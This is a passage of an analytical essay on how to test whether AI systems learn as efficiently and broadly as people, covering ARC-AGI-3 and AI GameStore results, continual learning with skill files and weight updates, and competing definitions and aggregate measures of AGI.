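The comparison probably favors Astra somewhat. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished within a 90-minute session, so they had good reason to hurry and little reason to save actions. Since a click takes a person a fraction of a second, trying something was often quicker than thinking about it. ARC Prize did notice that some participants restarted levels to find a more efficient solution, although they weren't paid to do so.

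Comparing costs reverses the ranking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people $115 per session, or $12.78 per attempted game, plus the $5 bonus for finishing. At the 42% completion rate on the public games, that came to about $35 per finished game. Astra cost roughly ten times as much per finished game as people, although the private games are harder and people would probably finish fewer of them.

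ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a person's brain uses in a session would cost about 0.6 cents if bought as electricity. It considers this a closer comparison with AI than the participant's fee. But OpenAI's price has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, so comparing it with the cost of a brain's energy alone makes the AI look much less efficient than it is.

### What ARC Prize concludes

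ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone. It concludes that the model surpassed people by the benchmark's own measure of action efficiency and that this is meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it doesn't conclude that Astra is AGI. The games are small, their rules are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, none of which is true of work outside a game.

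OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was bolder. According to Live Science, he suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model.

ARC Prize had encouraged people to read a lot into the benchmark. It began its April post on human performance by claiming that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and described the human results as proof that AGI hadn't arrived. Five months later a model learned these games more efficiently than most people who finished them. But ARC Prize had also said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and its definition requires a system to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Unfamiliar turn-based puzzles are only one kind of skill. So although the May failures were good evidence that models then lacked an ability people have, the September success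 shows only that a model has that ability in this setting.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### A hundred games, two minutes each

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a much wider range of games. Their ideal test would cover every game that people could invent and enjoy, and give the machine as much play as the people it competes against. They argue that people design games to practise skills they need elsewhere, such as planning and dealing with other people, so a system that could learn any such game would need most of those skills.

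The first version has 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, and human players then tested it and asked for changes. This took about half an hour per game. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of the games private.

The 106 people recruited online each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes per game. Seven models also had two minutes per game, but the clock stopped after every second while the model chose its actions for the next. Models received a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, they didn't have to discover the aim.

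Ying and colleagues set the median human score at 100 for each game. The best model averaged 8.5. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people because they paused to reason. Three annotators had rated how much each game depended on seven abilities, and the models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

The average is a geometric mean, so a few complete failures lower it sharply. For two games, it is the square root of the product of the scores, so scores of 100 and 1 give 10, while the ordinary average would be 50.5. Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that scored 20 on two-thirds of the games and 1 on the rest would average about 7, close to the actual results. The models made some progress on most games, usually reaching 10% to 30% of the human level, but almost none on the other 30% to 40%. They beat the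 median person on a handful of easy games.

The seven models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. Their successors scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026 but almost perfectly by autumn, so the 8.5 figure is poor evidence of what current models can do with commercial games. AI GameStore may remain hard because many of its games require quick reactions, and a model that commits to a second of moves at a time can't respond to an obstacle that appears halfway through that second.

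## Keeping what has been learned

A lawyer who passed the bar exam in July can still draft a contract in September. Human milestones rarely include an explicit requirement to retain what was learned, because people who pass such exams don't forget the subject right away. But a language model that has just read a Kalamang grammar in its input loses all of it when the session ends.

Three terms help in describing what lasts:

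- **Retention** is how much of a skill remains after a delay.
- **Accumulation** is adding new skills to old ones, so that a student who has studied ten chapters knows all ten and not just the last.
- **Interference** is the damage that new learning does to old, as when someone who takes up Italian starts putting Italian words into her Spanish.

*When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) measures forgetting as the final score on an old task minus the score straight after learning it. Someone who got 80% in June and 65% in September would score −15.

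A three-month wait tests a person's memory, but it has no effect on a model, because stored weights don't change. Intervening events, such as further training or a rewrite of its notes, can harm what the model has learned. The exam on an imaginary country's commercial code would therefore have to give the model a month's worth of other work before the second sitting.

### Context, notes and weights

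A machine can keep what it has learned in its context (its current input), in notes that the harness saves and can add to later input, or in its weights.

A test has to separate what an agent has saved from what is still in its context. *PAST-Bench* (2026) does so by clearing the context between sessions, so the agent can improve only through what it saved.

Developers rarely change the weights of a model in use. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model spreads its knowledge across the whole network, so adjusting the weights for one lesson disturbs others. In the brain, by contrast, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. The other reason is administrative. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that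 every benchmark report, safety review and integration test refers to a particular set of weights, so an update leaves the developer without valid test results.

### The worker with a notebook

A language model with saved notes is much like a very capable worker who each night forgets everything that has happened since her first day at work. She keeps a notebook and reads it each morning. What she knew before she was hired corresponds to pretraining.

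| Yardstick | Without the notebook | With the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a new video game in one sitting | Passes | Passes |
| Pass the bar exam after ten weeks of study | Fails, unless one day's study is enough | Passes if the notes are good and she may bring them in |
| Become useful in a new job within six months | Starts again every morning | Depends on what she can write down |

Most benchmarks that machines have done well on resemble the first row. Kalamang translation and the ARC-AGI-3 games fit into one session, so a learner with no lasting memory can pass them.

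The third row is the hardest to judge. If her notebook reaches 100,000 words, reading it takes about seven hours, which is the whole working day. A model reads that much in seconds, although each reading costs money. More seriously, she has to decide what to write down before she knows what she will need. She may also learn things that she can't put into words, such as how a particular client sounds when he is about to cancel.

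Philosophers have long asked whether the notebook counts as part of the learner. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook. They argued that the address is one of Otto's beliefs because the notebook, which he always carries and trusts, does for him what memory does for other people.

By that standard the worker's notebook is part of her, and a yardstick should allow it if she would also have it at work. The study allowance still matters, because a notebook she filled during the study period records her own learning, while one a predecessor left is study material, like a textbook.

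### Skill files

Many AI agents now keep such notes in a standard form called a skill file. Each file holds written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with programs to run. The agent sees each file's name and description, and opens the file if it looks relevant. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) summarises an earlier test, SkillsBench, in which files prepared by people raised scores by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 87 tasks, although scores fell on 13 tasks.

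Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, tested a service that writes skill files automatically. They work for Zep AI, which sells it. The main experiment had three stages:

1. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every task, and the benchmark's own checker marked the results.
2. Zep's software turned the successful attempts into skill files, replacing names and other one-off details with placeholders.
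3. Three cheaper models attempted the same tasks with and without the files.

The tasks covered bank customer support, writing code to operate apps, and office administration. Pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark.

The cheaper models repeated the teacher's tasks, so the results are mostly evidence that one model can follow another's notes. On the banking tasks, the gain was 17.0 points where Opus had succeeded in all four attempts and only 0.6 where it had never succeeded. Chalef and colleagues say that the main experiments don't test transfer to new tasks.

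One test of transfer used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. A small model, Qwen3-8B, played 204 training games, and Zep wrote 22 skill files from its own attempts. The model then played 134 games in rooms it hadn't seen. Its success rate was 42.8% without the files and 75.4% with them.

A second version of the experiment makes that improvement look less impressive. In the first version, every game came with the same worked example, about putting an object somewhere, even when the task was to heat or clean something. When the researchers supplied an example of the right type, the model scored 74.6% with no skill files and 82.8% with them. One suitable example helped about as much as all the files had. The lessons carried over to new rooms, but only within six familiar types of task.

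Notes on similar tasks can also interfere with each other. One version of an app task asked for songs that the user had "liked and downloaded", and another asked for songs "liked or downloaded". Zep's software merged the two and kept only one rule. Two of the nine model settings did worse on that task with the files than without them.

### Practice before writing

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of producing a skill file, using 83 tasks from SkillsBench and the same model, GPT-6 Luna, throughout. Each pass rate comes from five attempts per task.

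| Where the skill file came from | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill file | 45.5% |
| The agent wrote it just before attempting the task | 42.9% |
| People wrote it | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, with its original instructions for improving files | 55.9% |
| Skill∞, with instructions it had refined itself | 60.7% |

In Skill∞, an agent starts with an almost empty file and tries practice tasks. It reads the record of what went wrong, then writes as many as four revised versions of the file, which a separate reviewing agent can reject. The original instructions also let the first agent read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions.

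The difference between 42.9% and 60.7% therefore comes mainly from practice with feedback. An agent that writes its notes before trying the task can only write down what it already believes. The comparison with people is less even, because the people who wrote the SkillsBench files couldn't correct their advice after watching GPT-6 Luna fail. Their files still did better in finance, science and cybersecurity.

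Each finished file served a single task, so the 60.7% doesn't show that a skill learned on one task helped with another. Only the instructions for improving files carried over between tasks. Skill∞ refined these on a few tasks and then used them on all 83, which raised the pass rate from 55.9% to 60.7%. One refinement was to keep a revision that tied with the previous version only if the record showed progress on the fault the revision was meant to fix. At least one task, exporting the parts of a 3D scene, seems to have appeared in both the refinement and the final test, but a single task can change the average by at most 1.2 points.

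### Keeping the wrong things

Agents do much worse when nobody checks their notes. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their skill files for 30 rounds without finding out whether the changes helped. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate was 8.4 points lower after one round and 13.0 points lower after 30. GPT-6.1-Sol's was 7.3 and 11.5 points lower. Most of the damage came from deleting details that the models wouldn't have known on their own. Restoring those details recovered 10.4 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 7.9 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

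*Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026) describes Continual-ARC, a benchmark that retests agents after a delay. A grid puzzle disappears while the agent works on others, then returns with a new input, so the agent must apply the same rule again rather than repeat its old answer. Each wrong answer or extra demonstration counts against an allowance of 16, and an agent that remembers the rule should use less of it.

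GPT-6 Luna tried this in three harnesses. When the agents chose what to keep, their notes saved almost nothing. One agent loaded its skill files on nearly every return, but the files contained only general advice. The agents were able to record the lesson when the researchers told them to keep one working program per puzzle, and they then saved between 17% and 62% of what it was possible to save.

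Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had success with programs in *Better, Faster, Stronger*. Their agent played 200 rounds of a simulated environment, revised its saved programs after every ten, and was tested on 30 separate rounds. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, success rose from about 67% to nearly 100%, while the agent wrote about an eighth as much text per round. In Crafter, an open-ended survival game, it still made less than 30% of the possible progress. Saved programs seem to help most where the same routine keeps coming up.

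### Writing lessons into the weights

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, they asked the models new questions about the first 19, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

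The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when its training had simply repeated each fact, and 46% when the training had used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model retained the first fact about equally well however they had taught it, but retention was about 8% when the later facts came as repeated statements and about 46% when they came as varied examples.

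The model retained some of the forgotten material. The researchers looked at facts taught by repetition on which the model now failed every question. Training had raised the probability the model assigned to each fact's original sentence, and typically 69% of that increase remained. Similarly, people sometimes can't recall a name but recognise it at once.

*When Skills Remain But Access Fails* reports an even sharper loss with skills. Models learned to choose software tools in the right order and fill in the right values. Depending on the method, they got 77% to 84% of requests exactly right immediately after training, but none after training on later skills. Exact marking exaggerates the loss, since one wrong value fails the whole request, but learning a new procedure rarely makes people forget an old one so completely.

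Notes worked far better in the Zorvathine experiment. With the fact in its input, the original model answered 91% of questions acceptably, though the marking was more lenient than for the 46% result. But O'Neill and colleagues used models with only 4 and 8 billion weights, and larger ones may forget less. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three established remedies for forgetting: training on old material alongside the new, limiting changes to important weights, and adding capacity for new skills.

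### Is continual learning the missing part?

Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Sutskever, whose ideal AI is like a 15-year-old who learns on the job, agreed. Transformer contrasts their view with those of two people at Anthropic: Amodei, who said the problem might be easier than it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas, who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agrees with Patel that agents must keep learning from experience, but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

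In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel also gives the case against his own position. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep all six months in its context without changing its weights. Exabase (2026), a company that sells memory software, equates ten million tokens with about a year of an agent's daily conversations. Six months would then be about five million tokens, five times what a million-token context holds. That gap doesn't look impossible to close.

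Patel replies that a context can't grow forever, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. Lessons left in one context also never reach the model's other users. He thinks the most valuable training material appears only when models do real work.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of contexts and notes. An agent works through a series of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with confusing labels that change halfway through. The researchers measure how much higher it scores than the same agent does when it tackles each problem without experience of the others, then divide this gain by the largest gain possible. An agent that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

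Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, when it kept the whole history in its context, and gained 18.2% when it had to rely on a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% and 7.8% respectively. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that they were wrong. These results favour long contexts over notes, but the agents still missed most of the possible improvement. The results don't show how far the models were behind people, because the ranking doesn't include any people. The researchers also didn't test updates to the weights.

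Those two models came out in February and March 2026, and learning within a session seems to be improving fast. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, published in July, estimates that agents' learning speed in long runs doubles about every three months. The same month, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex card-based game, even though they could take notes. By October, Epoch AI had found that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. Finding such a card is good play, but the scores alone don't show whether Astra learned the trick from earlier games or worked it out again each time.

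On this evidence, notes and long contexts already serve some of the purposes of continual learning. They work well when the lesson is a procedure that can be written down and checked, and when the same kind of task recurs. They haven't yet matched the abilities that make an employee valuable after six months, such as noticing what is worth remembering and applying it to problems that look different. Judging by published work, Douglas's prediction also looks premature for weight updates, though companies may have better methods they haven't disclosed.

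Companies might not let deployed models change their own weights even if the problem of forgetting were solved. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that customers trust a model because it works the same way today as it did yesterday, and that one that kept learning could behave differently for each customer. A company can also read an agent's notebook, correct a bad entry and copy the notebook to other agents. It can't easily do any of this with a lesson spread across billions of weights.

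## From a few milestones to general learning ability

By late 2026, AI systems had learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people, and the best coding agents had written working programs in languages that hardly anybody uses. It is tempting to draw a much larger conclusion from results like these:

1. The system learned several skills from about as much study or practice as people need.
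2. People who can learn those skills can learn most other things that people learn.
3. So the system can learn most things that people can.

The second premise is only about people, as it was in the argument from exams. One way to repair the argument is to show that learning abilities correlate in machines as they do in people. The other is to show that the skills were a fair sample of everything people learn, in which case it doesn't matter how the abilities are related.

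### Why it works for people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method used to find a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores. One of these is a general factor, called g. *AI Evaluation* (2014) quotes a description of g as common to all cognitive tasks "including learning tasks". Inferring general learning ability from a few milestones depends on g covering learning tasks. Most modern intelligence tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

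Correlations on their own support less than one might expect. Suppose that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. Someone in the top 2% on one test will then, on average, be only around the top 16% on another. Adding more tests helps, but not for long. If $r$ is the correlation between any two tests, the average score on $k$ tests has this correlation with the score on a new one:

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

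When $r$ is 0.5, this value is 0.5 for one test, 0.63 for four and 0.67 for ten. It never rises above 0.71, however many tests the person takes.

Inferring general learning ability from a few milestones works as well as it does for people largely because they share so many basic abilities. Correlations describe how people differ, so they reveal little about abilities that nearly all healthy adults have, such as remembering what happened this morning. A law firm that hires a graduate doesn't check whether she will still know her colleagues' names next week. But a machine can pass the same exam and lack an ability that every human candidate has.

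### Do machine abilities go together?

Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found this pattern in a factor analysis of 591 models' scores on 12 tests, and a general factor accounted for much of it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and another 2024 study as evidence that AI systems' capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computing used to pretrain them.

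The link with computing suggests that the scores could rise together simply because a company that can afford more pretraining gives its model more law, mathematics and code at the same time. This would happen whether or not the model had become a better learner. Ilić and Gignac's title asks whether such results indicate "artificial general intelligence or achievement", and correlations among finished scores can't answer that. A useful analysis would measure how much each model improves on a range of new tasks after the same study, and check whether those gains are correlated.

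Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories. An analysis of a hundred such models could find a strong general factor without revealing that none of them can store such memories.

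Individual models can also differ greatly from the average pattern. Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC's older puzzles but failed almost completely at the games. Coding agents with similar scores for fixing Python bugs scored anywhere from 11% to nearly 100% in esoteric programming languages.

The same score may mean different things for a person and a model. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) describes a visual test that people either solve almost perfectly or fail entirely. Most models scored between 30% and 60%, while guessing would give about 3%. The paper takes this as evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning. Unreliable visual perception seems just as likely to me, but under either explanation, psychologists' experience with human scores is a poor guide to what a model's 45% predicts. On the whole set of visual tests, the best of the 39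 models, GPT-5.5, scored 55.9%, and models generally did better on memory than on spatial reasoning.

### Which tasks, and who picks them

Sampling avoids all these difficulties. Imagine a complete list of the skills people can learn. A tester draws five at random, gives the system the usual human study allowance for each, and finds that it learns all five. A system that could learn only half the list would manage this about 3% of the time, so "most things" would already be a reasonable conclusion. After $n$ successes in $n$ draws, the tester can be 95% confident that the system can learn at least this share of the list:

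$$0.05^{1/n}$$

That is 74% after ten successes and 90% after thirty. A few milestones can therefore be enough if somebody picks them at random.

There is no complete list of the skills people can learn, and researchers choose tasks that are cheap to run and easy to mark. Law exams, Kalamang sentences, Brainfuck programs and grid games can all be done on a screen. They leave out skills such as looking after a toddler, which someone would have to watch the learner do.

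The number of kinds of task also matters more than the number of questions. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on 55 private games is strong evidence that it would do well on other games from the same studio. But all 55 are turn-based puzzles on a grid, so as evidence of breadth they are closer to a single sample.

Some tests are unrepresentative by design. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in more than 100 subjects. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the organisers put each submission to AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and experts then narrowed those down. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. That score is weak evidence of how models handled specialists' questions in general, since they had already answered about four-fifths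 of the submissions correctly. By February 2026 the top score was 48.4%. In September, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* announced that an updated version had replaced some easy questions with harder ones.

The milestones that companies announce have the opposite bias, because companies prefer to announce successes.

Developers then start training for the test. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a cycle in which a system saturates a test, people notice the test's flaws, and somebody designs another. Replacing a test is sometimes moving the goalposts, but even a sound test needs replacing once developers have prepared for it, because its tasks are no longer a random draw from the possible skills. It would be fairer to publish the list of possible skills and draw the ones to test only after the developer has finished the model.

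### Four tests joined together

Forecasters need questions that somebody can eventually settle, so they often define general AI as success on several named tests. A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. It has four parts. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) passes on a count from February 2026 by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who considered three of them met:

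| Requirement | Model credited |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | GPT-4 |
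| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None yet |

That count was generous. The question asks for one system that can do everything on the list, and Mollick credited three different models. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, and a large sample of the web probably contains more than ten SAT papers, which would break the question's limit. Without that limit, a single current model could very likely meet the first three requirements, because current models are much stronger than the three Mollick credited.

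Only the game has a study allowance in the usual sense, and its 100 hours are about 50 times what DeepMind's human tester had for each Atari game. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a limit of 30 minutes. In November 2025 it was still open, and the forecasters' estimate was April 2026. Given the autumn's results on ARC-AGI-3, a current model might well manage the 100-hour version, although ARC's games wait for the player to move and this one doesn't. The game is also well known, since people have been writing guides to it for decades and a pretrained model has probably read some.

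A stricter Metaculus question adds a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges may use tricks, a set of programming problems, and the assembly of a model Ferrari from written instructions. It also requires an average of 90% on a broad question set and at least 75% in every subject, so that a system can't make up for ignorance of one subject with high scores in the others. Both questions are good for settling bets, but they cover a tiny sample of what people can learn, and developers have had years to read them.

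### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a theory of human abilities instead of a list of feats. By their definition, an AGI's mental abilities must be at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They then adapt CHC theory into ten areas and give each one 10 points out of 100:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
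| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no later models, so the score of 57 is over a year old and probably too low for the best current systems. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", the ability to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Models that can learn ARC's games must be doing something very similar.

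The total mostly measures what a system already knows and can do. Storing memories is worth 10 points, inferring rules from examples 4, and adaptation 1. A system that couldn't learn anything new could therefore score about 85.

The memory score depends on which memory aids a system may use, and testers can reasonably disagree about that. The sample tasks include recalling a shopping list from an earlier session and formatting accounts to a standard that the user explained that week. An agent with a notebook could do both. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a very long context to make up for missing memory, and they expect the method to fail once a job needs weeks of accumulated detail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a more general complaint. CHC theory has a great deal of evidence behind it, but whoever applies it must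 still decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory aids to allow and how to weight the areas.

According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten areas also omit six of the 16 abilities on a standard list, all of them physical or sensory. The definition therefore largely excludes learning to drive or to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, although most people can learn both.

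Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, lists learning as one of ten faculties. The others are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The framework divides learning into six kinds, including learning by watching, by practice and from reward. Reddy's challenge of assembling an appliance after watching a mechanic would fit under learning by watching. The framework also distinguishes failing to take in a new fact, which is a failure of learning, from losing it later, which is a failure of memory.

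The framework doesn't yet provide any scores. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, because Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

Their proposed profile shows what share of adults a system beats on each faculty. They discuss a system that is above the human median on all ten. Few people would meet that standard, although it sounds like a description of an ordinary person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in 11.

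### Equal averages, unequal profiles

Suppose two hypothetical systems are tested in ten areas. The first scores 60% in every area, while the second scores 100% in five and 20% in the rest. Both average 60%, but few people would call them equally general.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average for this reason and uses a family of averages instead. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$:

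$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, $M_p$ is the ordinary mean. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. $M_p$ becomes the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the lowest score as $p$ falls without limit. Fourati's measure is the average of $M_p$ as $p$ goes from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
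| Mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 45 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 33 |
| Fourati's measure | 60 | 45 |
| Minimum | 60 | 20 |

Fourati's measure cuts GPT-5's total from 58, an earlier version of the Hendrycks figure, to 24. The direction is right, but the exact number depends heavily on GPT-5's zero for storing memories, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which brings GPT-5's geometric mean to 16. Using a thousandth of full marks instead would give about 31, with no change in GPT-5's abilities. Fourati also tried raising the memory score to 30% and leaving the rest alone, which adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but lifts the geometric mean to about 55.

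The right measure depends on how many areas a typical task needs. If every task needed only one, the uneven system could learn half of them very well, and the mean would be a fair summary. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that understanding a film takes sight, hearing and working memory together. If each task needs strength in three areas chosen at random, the uneven system can handle only one task in 12. Most of what people learn probably needs several areas at once, as the film does, so a low score in a basic ability should count for much more than a tenth of the total.

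The g-index, the computable stand-in for Chollet's formula, by contrast favours the uneven system. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues wanted to reward high skill strongly, so they put it in an exponent. Other things being equal, a task on which the system has skill $\theta$ contributes in proportion to $e^{6\theta}$. The even system, with 0.6 on every task, gets about 37. The uneven one gets 403 on its good tasks and 3 on its bad ones, for an average of about 203, more than five times as high. Although the index is named after the general factor in human intelligence, it was meant to measure how far a system generalises beyond its training examples, and it shouldn't be used to measure breadth.

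Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2021, based on difficulty. Suppose two systems each solve 50 tasks out of 100. One solves the 50 easiest, while the other's 50 are scattered from the easiest to the hardest. By their measure, the two are equally capable but the first is more general, because it can do everything up to a certain difficulty. This avoids dividing the mind into areas, but somebody has to decide what counts as difficult. On a human scale of difficulty, language models' successes look scattered, since the models can solve research problems in mathematics and still miscount the mugs in a photograph.

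### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models directly for this unevenness, using 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to succeed across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The weakest models' scores fell much further. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

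Random mistakes would explain much of the drop for the best models. Someone who is right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The 86% therefore may not reflect any weakness beyond the occasional mistakes already visible in the single-try score. It does show how much those mistakes matter in longer work. At 97% accuracy per step, a 20-step job is completed without a mistake only 54% of the time.

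The selection also favoured easy questions that models get wrong. At least one of five models from spring 2026 had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd. The models would presumably be more reliable on easy questions chosen without this filter.

A claim about learning needs the same care. If a system learns a new game in nine attempts out of ten, it would be misleading to report only its best run, or to report that it "failed to learn" because of the one failure. Testers should repeat the private exam or unfamiliar language task several times, each from a fresh start, and report how many runs succeeded.

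### People aren't fully general either

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are the wrong standard for general intelligence. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Programs have learned to tell from a photograph of the retina whether somebody smokes, and to recover passwords from the sound of typing. Unaided people apparently can't learn to do either, so they aren't general by his definition.

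He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's fibres and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture, and LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The scrambling wouldn't affect a computer program that made no assumption about which points were neighbours.

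Yampolskiy is right that human learning has limits, but this doesn't weaken the inference from milestones, which concludes only that a system can learn most things *people* can. His argument works better as a reason to be careful with the word "general". A machine might learn thousands of things that no person could and still be unable to learn to fold laundry. A test made up of human skills would measure its failure to fold laundry but none of the abilities that people lack.

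He goes too far when he suggests that the programs of 2020, combined into one agent, would already outperform any person on average across all possible problems. That agent would be the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues warned about. It would have many skills, but he gives no reason to think it could learn new ones.

Other critics complain that definitions of AGI exclude nearly everyone. The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that a system able to do anything any human can do would have to be a genius at everything, which no person is. It argues for a definition that at least the average person would meet. One reader replied that the title should be reversed, because unusually able people do most of what makes humanity interesting or would make AGI dangerous.

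That reply is a good reason to have a separate name for a machine with the abilities of the best scientists, but not to deny that ordinary people have general intelligence. The complaint is also much stronger against definitions based on finished performance than against those based on learning, because most people can't play chess, keep accounts or speak Portuguese, but most could make a decent start on learning any of them.

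Another reader proposed a standard that takes this into account, under which an AGI should perform every computer task as well as the median person who has had a month of training. This is a human-learning yardstick, and a better one than most. But a month is far too short for learning medicine and far too long for learning a card game, and requiring success on every task would again rule out almost everybody. A tester could fix both problems by choosing skills at random, allowing as much time for each as most adults would need to learn it, and requiring success on a large share of them. An ordinary adult would have a good chance of passing that test.
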